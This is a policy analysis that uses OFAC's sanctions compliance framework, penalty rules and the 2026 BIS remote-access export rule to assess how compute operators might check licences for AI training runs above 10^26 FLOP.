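# OFAC's sanctions compliance framework as a model for compute operators that check AI training licences

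## Sanctions checks at banks and licence checks at compute operators

Economic sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular countries, organisations or people. Governments impose them, but private firms do much of the daily work of applying them. A bank, for instance, compares the parties to a payment with an official list and stops any payment that sanctions prohibit. A firm's sanctions compliance program consists of the policies, people and systems it uses for this work.

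Since 2023, several AI policy researchers have proposed a comparable role for compute operators, the companies that run or rent out AI chips at scale. In the strictest version, a developer would need a licence before training a very large AI model, and the operator would have to check it before providing access to the chips. No international licence of this kind exists. The nearest rule in force is a US export control on remote access to advanced chips, published on 19 November 2026.

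### A payment at a bank

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces sanctions against targets that include foreign governments, terrorists, drug traffickers and people who spread weapons of mass destruction. Some of its programs bar nearly all dealings with a territory, such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. Most programs also target individuals and companies named on the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List). Anyone in the United States, and any US citizen or company abroad, must freeze a listed party's property and generally may not deal with that party. This duty applies to many businesses besides banks, so a shipping company must keep a parcel if it finds that a listed person has an interest in it.

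Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio asks its bank to send $48,000 to a timber merchant in Dubai. The bank's software first compares the names in the payment order with the SDN List. Compliance staff call this filtering, which means checking a transaction before it is executed. The merchant's director shares a name with a listed arms dealer, so the software produces an alert, a possible match that a person has to confirm or reject. The bank holds the payment. An analyst obtains the director's date of birth, sees that he is twenty years younger than the arms dealer, writes down why the match was false and releases the money the same afternoon.

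If the analyst instead learns that two listed men own 30 and 25 per cent of the merchant, the bank must block the payment, even though the merchant itself is on no list and neither man has a majority. OFAC's "50 Percent Rule" adds together the holdings of blocked persons, and 55 per cent is enough. The bank must freeze the money instead of sending it back, and report the blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. The law also forbids some transactions in which no blocked person has an interest, for example because the goods are bound for a territory under embargo. The firm may simply refuse these.

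OFAC makes exceptions to its prohibitions by issuing licences. A general licence lets anyone who meets its terms carry out certain transactions, while a specific licence authorises a particular applicant to do something that sanctions would otherwise prohibit. A bank therefore sometimes looks for a licence, but only after it finds a transaction that sanctions appear to prohibit.

OFAC's 2019 framework for compliance programs has five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The internal controls should let a firm identify, interdict, escalate and report activity that may break the rules, and keep records of it.

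### The proposed training licence

A licence for AI training would be tied to a quantity of computation. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes data. This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as one multiplication. The example used throughout is a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, taken from Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order, since revoked, that required developers to report runs above that size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a run would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip, for 90 days. A run on faster chips would need fewer of them, but still a very large number.

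A developer planning a run above the threshold would apply to a regulator. The regulator would assess the risks and enter its approval in a licence register, the official record of who holds a licence and what it covers. The developer would then order the chips. Before releasing them, the operator would check the customer and the order against the register entry.

The proposal grew out of the know-your-customer (KYC) check, by which a bank establishes who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should require the same check from firms that rent out AI chips. Their immediate concern was a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese firms could still rent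 the same chips over the internet. Under their scheme, an operator would verify the identity and owners of any customer above a threshold, ask for a general account of the purpose, keep records and report customers that fitted a high-risk profile. They suggested the SDN List as one source for that profile.

Egan and Heim did not propose a training licence, but they saw that compute operators could check compliance with later rules triggered by the size of a training run. They also drew two warnings from banking. Compliance with the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act stayed low from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. And once banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began to split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split a large training run into smaller parts.

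In that scheme, refusal depended mainly on who the customer was. *Governing Through the Cloud* also made the release of chips depend on the regulatory steps a developer had taken for the run. Heim and colleagues gave operators four jobs: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. As part of enforcement, regulation could require an operator to refuse compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained the relevant approvals. The paper presented this as a conceptual model and acknowledged that it lacked, among other things, formal rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, channels between operators and regulators, and a clear division of authority between government and industry. Banks already follow roughly similar procedures, which is why sanctions compliance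 is worth examining in detail.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), a paper dated 2024, proposes that governments first require notice of large runs, then risk assessments, and perhaps eventually prior approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A data center responsible for a run that broke the rules might also face sanctions, depending on how far it was to blame. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a worldwide system for halting training above a threshold. The system would use KYC checks and licensing to prevent violations, and would fine data centers when violations occur.

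Another design would build the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could require a cryptographic licence from some authority before performing a very large training run. The operator's own check would matter much less if most AI chips worked this way, but they do not. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour such mechanisms, concede that those that require hardware changes are among the least ready for use.

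Two papers rely more on records that operators already hold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists KYC for compute access among its monitoring mechanisms, and warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) proposes audits that would use allocation logs and billing records to add up the FLOP each cloud customer has received. Providers would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, or to accredited auditors. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to start, but a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports, whereas an operator that checks a licence before releasing chips can prevent an unlicensed run.

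### Why the operator

Far fewer compute operators can host the most advanced AI work than there are banks. Belfield estimates that oversight of this work could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because it depends on huge, expensive and visible installations. Most of the operators' customers would never face the check, because they use far less than 10^26 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends that verifiers first exclude as much hardware as possible that could not support a large run, to spare its owners the burden.

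Operators also know a good deal already. An order this large costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and Egan and Heim point out that it usually goes through a sales team, so the operator hears of it in advance. Once the chips are running, the operator bills by the chip-hour, and a chip-hour converts into computation:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds in use × share of the peak actually achieved

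The operator can calculate this without looking at the customer's code or data. It also controls the machines, so it can act on the result by withdrawing rented capacity at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

The case has two weak points. First, several of the largest operators train their own models or have close financial ties to a developer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that operators and developers linked in this way have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and call for outside scrutiny in those cases, since a firm checking its own licence is hardly independent. Second, the argument assumes that frontier training stays in a few large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters, and Belfield accepts that advances in such training would make his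 scheme much less compelling.

### What three kinds of operator can see

The term "compute operator" covers businesses that differ in how closely they are involved in a customer's computing. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure rents out servers that usually run the provider's own management software. A specialised GPU cloud (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip) rents out mainly AI servers, often as "bare metal", which means the customer is responsible for all the software while the operator keeps control of the network. A data-center landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers.

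| Operator | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see | How it could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity and payments; chips rented and hours used; power draw; traffic between servers; often how hard each chip is working | Code, data, the model in training | Close the account or withdraw the servers |
| GPU cloud renting bare metal | Customer's identity and payments; chips rented and hours used; power draw; traffic on its network | Code, data and most activity inside the server | Withdraw the servers or cut the network |
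| Landlord | Tenant's identity; space leased; power draw; who enters the building | Chip-hours, use of the chips and, unless the lease requires disclosure, their number and type | End the lease or cut the power |

The entries for clouds rest largely on Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others. The landlord's entry is an inference from what such a lease ordinarily covers. The rows overlap because large clouds also rent out bare metal, so the terms of the rental matter more than the type of company.

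Heim and colleagues judge billing data very hard for a customer to falsify, but a customer can fake much of the identity information it supplies. It can also disguise patterns of power use and network traffic, though this would probably reduce efficiency. This makes checking harder for the landlord, which has no chip-hours to count and must rely on the power meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would mistake other work for training.

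None of the three can ordinarily read a customer's code or data. They sell confidentiality as part of their service, and some cloud providers offer "confidential computing", hardware protection that prevents even the operator from seeing a customer's work. They can easily ask customers to state their purpose, but they would have difficulty verifying the answer.

### A forbidden party and a required permission

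The bank in Ohio was looking for a forbidden party in a transaction that was over within a day. A compute operator would have to confirm that a licence exists and covers the particular training run, which then goes on for months.

A bank that finds no match on OFAC's lists can make the payment if it has no other reason for concern, whereas a compute operator that finds no licence in the register for a run above the threshold must refuse it. OFAC doesn't publish a list of approved parties or certify that someone is absent from its lists. A misspelt name on a sanctions list may therefore let a prohibited payment through, while one in a licence register would delay a lawful project worth tens of millions of dollars and give the customer good reason to complain.

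The two checks also cover different things. A list-based sanctions check mostly needs to establish who the parties are and who owns them. A training licence would cover a particular run, and a licensed developer may also use the same chips for experiments, smaller models and services for users. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training consumes. If a customer has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, its largest run could therefore have used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the threshold and needs no licence, or 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly at the threshold. The bill would be the same in both cases, so the operator could not tell from it whether the run had reached the threshold.

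A bank can check a payment before executing it. A compute operator would also need to check a licence before releasing the chips, but the licence might lapse in the second month of the training run, or the run might grow beyond the amount of compute the regulator approved. The operator would need some way to notice such changes.

These differences suggest a test for each element of OFAC's framework, and for the more detailed standards in Part 504, New York's rule on screening systems at banks. An element transfers unchanged if it depends only on how a firm is organised. For example, a compliance officer can report directly to senior management in a data center as easily as in a bank. An element needs adapting if the task stays the same but the inputs change, as when screening software has to read a licence register instead of the SDN List. It needs redesign if it relies on a fact the operator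 cannot observe, such as which of a customer's jobs is the licensed run. The result can vary by operator. A cloud provider could adapt some controls by using its billing records, but the same controls may need redesign for a landlord who has no such records.

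## What the OFAC framework is and why firms follow it

On 2 May 2019 OFAC published *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, a twelve-page guide in which it strongly encourages firms to build a sanctions compliance program. The program's scale should depend on the firm's size, products, customers and locations. OFAC also acknowledges that its regulations do not require a formal program, but firms have good reason to follow the guide, largely because of how OFAC sets penalties.

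The guide describes five components of a compliance program. Management commitment means that senior managers approve the program and give its staff enough authority and money. Risk assessment means working out how the firm's customers, suppliers, products and locations could bring it into contact with a sanctioned party. Internal controls are written procedures for handling dealings that may be prohibited, and they should be easy to follow and suit the firm's daily work. Testing and auditing means that people independent of this work check whether the procedures function in practice. At least once a year, training teaches employees the rules that apply to their jobs.

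An appendix sets out ten root causes that OFAC found behind past violations:

1. The firm had no formal compliance program.
2. The firm misread the regulations or did not realise that they applied to it, for instance because it was a US-owned subsidiary abroad.
3. US staff approved, or otherwise helped with, deals between the firm's foreign offices and sanctioned parties.
4. Foreign buyers acquired US goods in order to pass them on to sanctioned people or countries, sometimes despite contracts that forbade it.
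5. Non-US firms sent payments for business with sanctioned parties through US banks, almost always in dollars.
6. Screening software missed a match, because the firm had not loaded the latest lists or allowed for spellings such as "Habana" and "Kuba".
7. The firm knew too little about its customers, such as who owned them or where they operated.
8. Compliance staff sat in scattered offices, misinterpreted the rules or had no formal way to escalate a difficult case.
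9. Firms used unusual payment or business methods to hide what they were doing.
10. Individual employees, often managers, caused or assisted violations, and some hid them from their own compliance staff.

A data center operator could make many of the same mistakes, such as using an old copy of the licence register, failing to find out who controls a customer, or letting each regional sales office interpret the training threshold in its own way. The causes involving US goods and dollar payments reflect how sanctions apply to firms abroad, and they would matter only if a licensing regime relied on something similar. OFAC drew the list from its own enforcement cases and gives no counts, so an operator can use it as a checklist but cannot tell which failure is most common.

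### Liability without fault

Civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so a firm is liable even if it did not know of the violation or intend it. The penalty clause in CustomsMobile's *§ 590.701*, an online copy of one OFAC regulation, applies to "any person who violates" a prohibition and sets no condition about that person's state of mind. Criminal punishment requires intent. Under the parallel clause for another sanctions program, also copied by CustomsMobile, a person who wilfully violates the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

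Suppose the analyst at the Ohio bank misreads a date of birth and releases a payment to the real arms dealer. The bank has violated the law, even though everyone there acted honestly. Liability under US export controls depends more on what a firm knew. A compliance program could have made the bank's mistake less likely and can reduce the penalty, but it would not have removed the bank's liability.

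OFAC sets the size of the penalty under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), the codified text of guidelines it first issued in 2008. They form Appendix A to Part 501 of OFAC's regulations and list "General Factors" for judging a case. Under General Factor E, OFAC may reduce a penalty after considering the existence, nature and adequacy of the firm's compliance program. Under General Factor F, it may reduce the penalty further if the program led the firm to correct the problem. OFAC may also count an effective program against a finding that the violation was "egregious", its term for the most serious cases.

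All of this is at OFAC's discretion, and the 2019 framework gives no percentage for the reduction, so a firm cannot work out in advance how much its program will save it. Having no program is a known risk, because OFAC reports that it frequently treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor.

Some parts of a compliance program are compulsory. Firms must keep records of certain transactions and file certain reports. These duties carry their own penalties, of up to $73,011 for failing to keep the required records and up to $3,642 for filing a report up to 30 days late.

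### The penalty for a $1 million transaction

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which sets the maximum civil penalty at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A firm that carried out one prohibited transaction worth $1 million could therefore be fined up to $2 million. OFAC (2025) set the fixed sum at $377,700 in January 2025. Agencies normally adjust such amounts for inflation every year, but a government shutdown prevented the collection of price data for October 2025. Vought (2026), in the White House budget office memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

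Twice the transaction is $2 million, so that is the statutory maximum here. OFAC then chooses a base penalty by asking whether the case was egregious and whether the firm disclosed the violation voluntarily:

| | Firm disclosed the violation | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | $188,850. Half the transaction would be $500,000, but the cap is lower. | $377,700. The amount comes from a schedule that rises with the value of the transaction, up to this cap. |
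| **Egregious** | $1,000,000, half the statutory maximum. | $2,000,000, the full statutory maximum. |

OFAC can raise or lower these amounts after weighing the General Factors. Disclosure halves the base penalty in both rows, which OFAC said in 2008 was meant to encourage firms to come forward. A finding that the case was egregious multiplies the base penalty by about 5.3.

A program can therefore save a firm money in two ways besides the reductions under Factors E and F. If it helps persuade OFAC that an undisclosed violation was not egregious, the base penalty falls by about $1.6 million. It may also uncover a violation that the firm could not otherwise have disclosed. In its account of the root causes, OFAC lists facts that have counted against firms, including reckless conduct, ignored warning signs, managers' knowledge of the violation, and the size and sophistication of the firm. A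 working program makes the first two less likely, though it may also produce records showing that managers knew.

### From recommendation to obligation

If OFAC decides on a civil penalty and the firm settles, OFAC's enforcement staff determine which elements the firm must add to its compliance program, and the settlement makes them binding. The framework's wording suits this use, because many of its points on auditing and training begin with "The organization commits to". OFAC publishes its settlements and recommends that other firms use them to improve their own programs, so the terms imposed on one firm can influence many others.

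OFAC has since supplemented the 2019 framework but has not replaced it. It issued guidance for the virtual-currency industry in 2021, and Willkie's *OFAC publishes "Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control"* (2026) reports that it published a general introduction to sanctions in June 2026. An April 2026 proposal on payment stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money, may matter more. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Proposes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act's Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), OFAC would for the first time require a category of US firms to have a sanctions compliance program.

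Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026) finds that the proposed requirements closely track the 2019 framework, including its five components. An issuer could face civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each day of violation. Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act AML/CFT and Sanctions Framework* (2026) notes a further $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to maintain an effective program. An issuer could therefore break the law by lacking a program, even if it never dealt with a sanctioned party.

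The rule that FinCEN and OFAC have proposed for payment stablecoin issuers would take effect twelve months after they finalise it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. It was still a proposal in early November 2026, when Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) appeared.

### What a licensing regime would have to supply

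A regulator could quickly copy the five components into a guide for compute operators, but operators would have little reason to follow it unless the regulator also had a prohibition, the power to enforce it, and penalties large enough to deter violations. The regulator would also have to give operators credit for good compliance programs, or the guide would add nothing to the incentive the penalties already create.

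The prohibition would have to apply to the operator as well as the developer. It might forbid an operator to provide compute for a run above 10^26 FLOP without a valid entry in the licence register. Lawmakers would then have to decide when to hold operators strictly liable. Strict liability seems reasonable when an operator releases 60,000 chips for a declared training run without checking the register, since the check is entirely within its power. It is much harder to defend when a customer secretly uses chips rented for other work to exceed the licensed amount, because the operator may be unable to detect this. Strict liability in that case could lead operators to demand access to customers' code or to refuse large customers. A sensible law might impose strict liability for the check before the operator releases the chips and require only reasonable care once the run has begun.

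OFAC's penalty amounts would also need changing. Suppose an operator earns $100 million from a contract for an unlicensed run. If the regulator copied OFAC's matrix and treated the contract as one transaction, the base penalty for a case that was neither egregious nor disclosed would be capped at $377,700, less than 0.4 per cent of the contract. A bank that charges $50 for a $1 million transfer would face the same base penalty, more than 7,000 times its fee. The cap makes sense for banks, which earn little from any one payment, but an operator could treat it as a minor expense. In an egregious case the base penalty would jump to $200 million, so the size of the penalty would depend mostly on how the regulator classified the violation.

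One solution is to count each day of unlicensed training as a separate violation. Over a 90-day run, a penalty of $377,700 a day would come to about $34 million. Either of the two daily penalties in the stablecoin proposal would come to $9 million, or $18 million if both applied throughout. Whether any of these would deter an operator depends on its profit and its chance of being caught. If the profit is $30 million and the regulator detects one unlicensed run in four, the fine must exceed $120 million for the operator to expect a loss. Regulators could instead raise the detection rate, which may be easier with a handful of huge training runs than with millions of payments.

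An operator that trains its own model has no contract from which to calculate the fine, so the law would need another measure, such as the market price of renting the same chips for the same period.

Credit for disclosure might be more useful in training licence enforcement than in sanctions enforcement. A bank usually discloses a payment that has already gone through, whereas an operator that reports an unlicensed run in its second week gives the regulator time to stop it. The penalty reduction could therefore be largest at the start of a run and shrink as training continues.

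### One enforcer or many

OFAC issues the licences, investigates violations and sets the penalties. A US firm deals with one agency and one set of guidelines. OFAC can also reach many foreign firms, because their dollar payments pass through US banks or their business involves US goods.

An international training licence would probably depend on many national enforcers, even if a single body kept the register. An international agency like the one Belfield proposes could report that a country was failing to enforce the rules, but it could not fine an operator there unless governments gave it that power.

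An operator that discovers an unlicensed run spread over its data centers in three countries could face three different rules. One country could halve the penalty for firms that come forward, another could give no credit and use the disclosure as evidence against the operator, and the third could have no penalty. The operator's lawyers might well advise it to say nothing, and its next customer might ask for chips in the third country. To avoid this, the participating states would need to agree on what counts as a violation, set a minimum penalty, recognise disclosures that firms make to any of them, and decide which state takes the lead when a run crosses borders.

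Such an agreement would still depend on each government's willingness to punish its own companies, which could be difficult where the operator is a major employer or supports a national AI champion. The Bank Secrecy Act was neglected for years before 1985, even though it was already in force in a country with a single national government.

### Paperwork and results

Critics of compliance programs argue that they reward firms for producing documents, whether or not the documents prevent violations. OFAC's own cases offer some support for this argument. OFAC describes managers at foreign subsidiaries who dealt with sanctioned parties even though the US parent had a full compliance program, and some of them hid this from the parent's compliance staff.

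More evidence comes from the rules against money laundering, which have required banks to maintain a compliance program since 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rules, requires each program to include internal controls, a compliance officer, training and independent audits, much as OFAC recommends. Yet FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that its existing program rules contain no standard for judging whether a program is effective.

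The rules on company ownership show how this can go wrong. Banks had to identify a corporate customer's owners every time the customer opened an account, even when nothing suggested that the owners had changed. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says that collecting the same information again has little value. FinCEN lifted the requirement in February 2026, and in November it proposed to make the change permanent.

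FinCEN has been trying to reform the program rules for several years. In 2024 it proposed that every program be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" and rest on a formal risk assessment. Many banks already carried out such assessments, and commenters complained that the proposal would add another formality. Some also wanted FinCEN to make clear that an effective program need not be perfect. FinCEN did not finalise the proposal in 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

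The new proposal would let banks move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers and discourage examiners and auditors from substituting their own judgment for a bank's reasonable choices. A bank that had properly established its program would face enforcement or significant supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. The Federal Reserve proposed related changes for its own banks in July. None of these program reforms was final when WilmerHale described them on 30 November 2026.

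FinCEN presents this as a shift from technical compliance to results, and it would probably remove some useless work. But it could also strengthen the incentive to produce paperwork. A bank would have to show, largely with documents, that it had established a proper program. After that, its regulators would have less room to question how well the program worked.

Defenders of OFAC's approach can reply that strict liability guards against this. OFAC gives credit for a sanctions program only if it considers the program adequate, and a firm with excellent documents is still liable for a prohibited payment. This is a good answer, but OFAC usually judges a program only after something has gone wrong. The framework doesn't compare violation rates at firms with and without programs. OFAC says the lack of a program was a root cause in numerous penalty cases, but that doesn't show how many violations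 a program would have prevented.

For compute operators, strict liability for the initial licence check is a better model than FinCEN's tolerance for isolated failures. A bank that processes millions of payments will inevitably miss some illicit ones, so it makes sense for FinCEN to concentrate on systemic problems. A compute operator might receive only a few orders above the training threshold in a year, and a single missed check could let someone train a model without a licence. With so few orders, a regulator could also judge results more easily, by comparing every order with the licence register.

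## Compute rules that already make operators check customers

No regulator yet asks a compute operator for proof that a training run has a licence, but US export controls already require some operators to find out who uses their chips. BIS administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The most demanding rule for operators is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds firms while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

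The rule addresses the rental gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips after the United States tightened sales to China. Data centers in those four countries bought the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers.

### What the rule requires

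New section 744.24 of the regulations requires a firm to obtain a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips and servers if it knows they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the D:5 countries. China here includes Hong Kong.

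BIS has long controlled exports such as a shipment of chips to Malaysia. Under the new rule, if an operator later starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this holds even if the chips stay in the same building under the same operator. An operator in Johor that lawfully bought its chips two years ago may therefore need a licence before it signs a new customer.

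WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. US companies get no exception for the data centers they run abroad. But data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside section 744.24, because a transfer (in-country) normally means a change of use or user within a foreign country, and no hardware leaves the United States when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia.

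BIS will review licence applications case by case. It can also notify a firm through an "is informed" letter that the firm needs a licence to supply specified items to a particular person or destination.

### How much computing 12 million TPP is

TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

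989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The chip can perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and 334 of them would exceed the threshold. The threshold is therefore a fixed amount of computing power, so operators do not need a new figure for each generation of chips.

TPP measures capacity, though, and a training threshold measures work done. To compare the two, suppose that 758 H100s train a model in 16-bit arithmetic and achieve 40 per cent of their peak:

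758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 333 million seconds, or about 10.6 years

In a 90-day run the same chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 2 per cent of the training threshold. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s at this utilisation, or more than 40 times the BIS threshold. (Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips implies that a run achieves only about 22 per cent of the peak.)

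The two thresholds therefore catch different customers. The table assumes that each customer rents H100s for 90 days from a data center in Europe and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation, and that the French developer does no work for a restricted company.

| Customer and use | Capacity | Work done in 90 days | Licence under section 744.24? | Training licence at 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
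| Chinese company running a chatbot on 800 chips | 12.7 million TPP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Chinese company training a model on 700 chips | 11.1 million TPP | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| French developer training one model on 40,000 chips | 633 million TPP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Chinese developer training one model on 40,000 chips | 633 million TPP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

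The capacity threshold is much easier for an operator to apply. It can count the chips in an order before releasing any of them, and it doesn't need to know whether the customer will train a model or run one. But TPP doesn't account for how long chips are used, so renting 800 chips for an hour counts the same as renting them for a year. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. An earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

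### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator can't stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. If it rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand to the same Chinese company, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they exceed 12 million. The rule combines the totals if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

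The rule is less clear about separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, it is unclear whether the operator must add the chips together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The firm sensibly advises companies to document the method they use, but two operators could document different methods and reach opposite answers about identical customers.

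A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. The customer would control 33 million TPP, but no operator would provide more than 12 million, and none would normally know about the other two. This is also structuring, and customers could use it to evade a training licence unless someone could combine the operators' records.

Indirect access is harder still to detect. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in that training, or merely provides models to such a company. Suppose a Singaporean firm with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a pricing model for a Chinese airline. An identity check would find no link to China, but the arrangement may need a licence if the operator knows about the airline.

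To learn about it, the operator has to ask its customer about the customer's business. Existing contracts may not give the operator a right to an answer, and the firm warns that operators may have to amend them. A bank has a milder version of this problem when it makes a payment for another bank's customer, because the payment order includes that customer's name. An order for chips need not mention the Chinese airline.

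### What counts as knowledge

The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An operator that suspects a customer is a front for a Chinese company therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions.

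The standard is still more forgiving than strict liability. If the operator asks for ownership documents, receives convincing forgeries and sees nothing else suspicious, it lacks knowledge, so the requirement doesn't apply. Under OFAC's strict liability, lack of knowledge was no defence for the Ohio bank that misread a date of birth.

Under the same BIS rule, anyone who ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for and whatever the shipper knows about the customer. The rule excludes recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. BIS could use a simple destination test here because a shipper always knows where the chips are going, but it needed a knowledge test for remote access because the final user's identity is much easier to hide.

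The knowledge test would be weak if firms could benefit from a customer's silence, so BIS added a presumption of knowledge. Before supplying chips, an exporter must obtain sufficient information about how the foreign data center screens its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide it, BIS treats that as a "red flag" and presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the red flag before going ahead.

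According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records covering the data center's KYC checks, including whether companies or people from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that it must follow BIS's KYC guidance and will need authorisation for any later change to a restricted use.

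An operator therefore has a commercial reason to keep good records, because one that can't describe its customers may be unable to buy more chips. The consequences are less certain when the operator's own customer refuses to answer, because the presumption concerns suppliers dealing with data centers. But an operator that ignores the refusal may be deliberately avoiding the facts, and BIS could infer knowledge from that.

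A training licence law could borrow this presumption for cases where a customer secretly exceeds its licensed amount, since strict liability is hard to defend there. A plain knowledge test would let an operator avoid liability by never asking. Under a presumption, the operator would have to ask for the purpose and planned size of any large job, and treat a refusal as a sign that the job needed a licence. The operator would need other evidence to catch a customer that lies.

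### Existing customers and recommender systems

Under the rule, a data center that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator that applies in December could miss the deadline because BIS is slow.

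The rule doesn't define a significant volume, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably has the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. WilmerHale also says the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat of future restrictions may still be effective, since an operator that loses access to new chips will soon struggle to compete. Losing that access could matter more to it than a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars.

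A training licence law would need its own transitional rule, because some runs would be under way when it took effect. Requiring a licence from the first day would mean stopping runs that were lawful when they began. A 90-day window would let a 90-day run finish before its developer needed a licence.

BIS made one exception to section 744.24 based on purpose. No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and one that generates new content doesn't qualify. Firms relying on the exception must file a report, for which BIS has published instructions.

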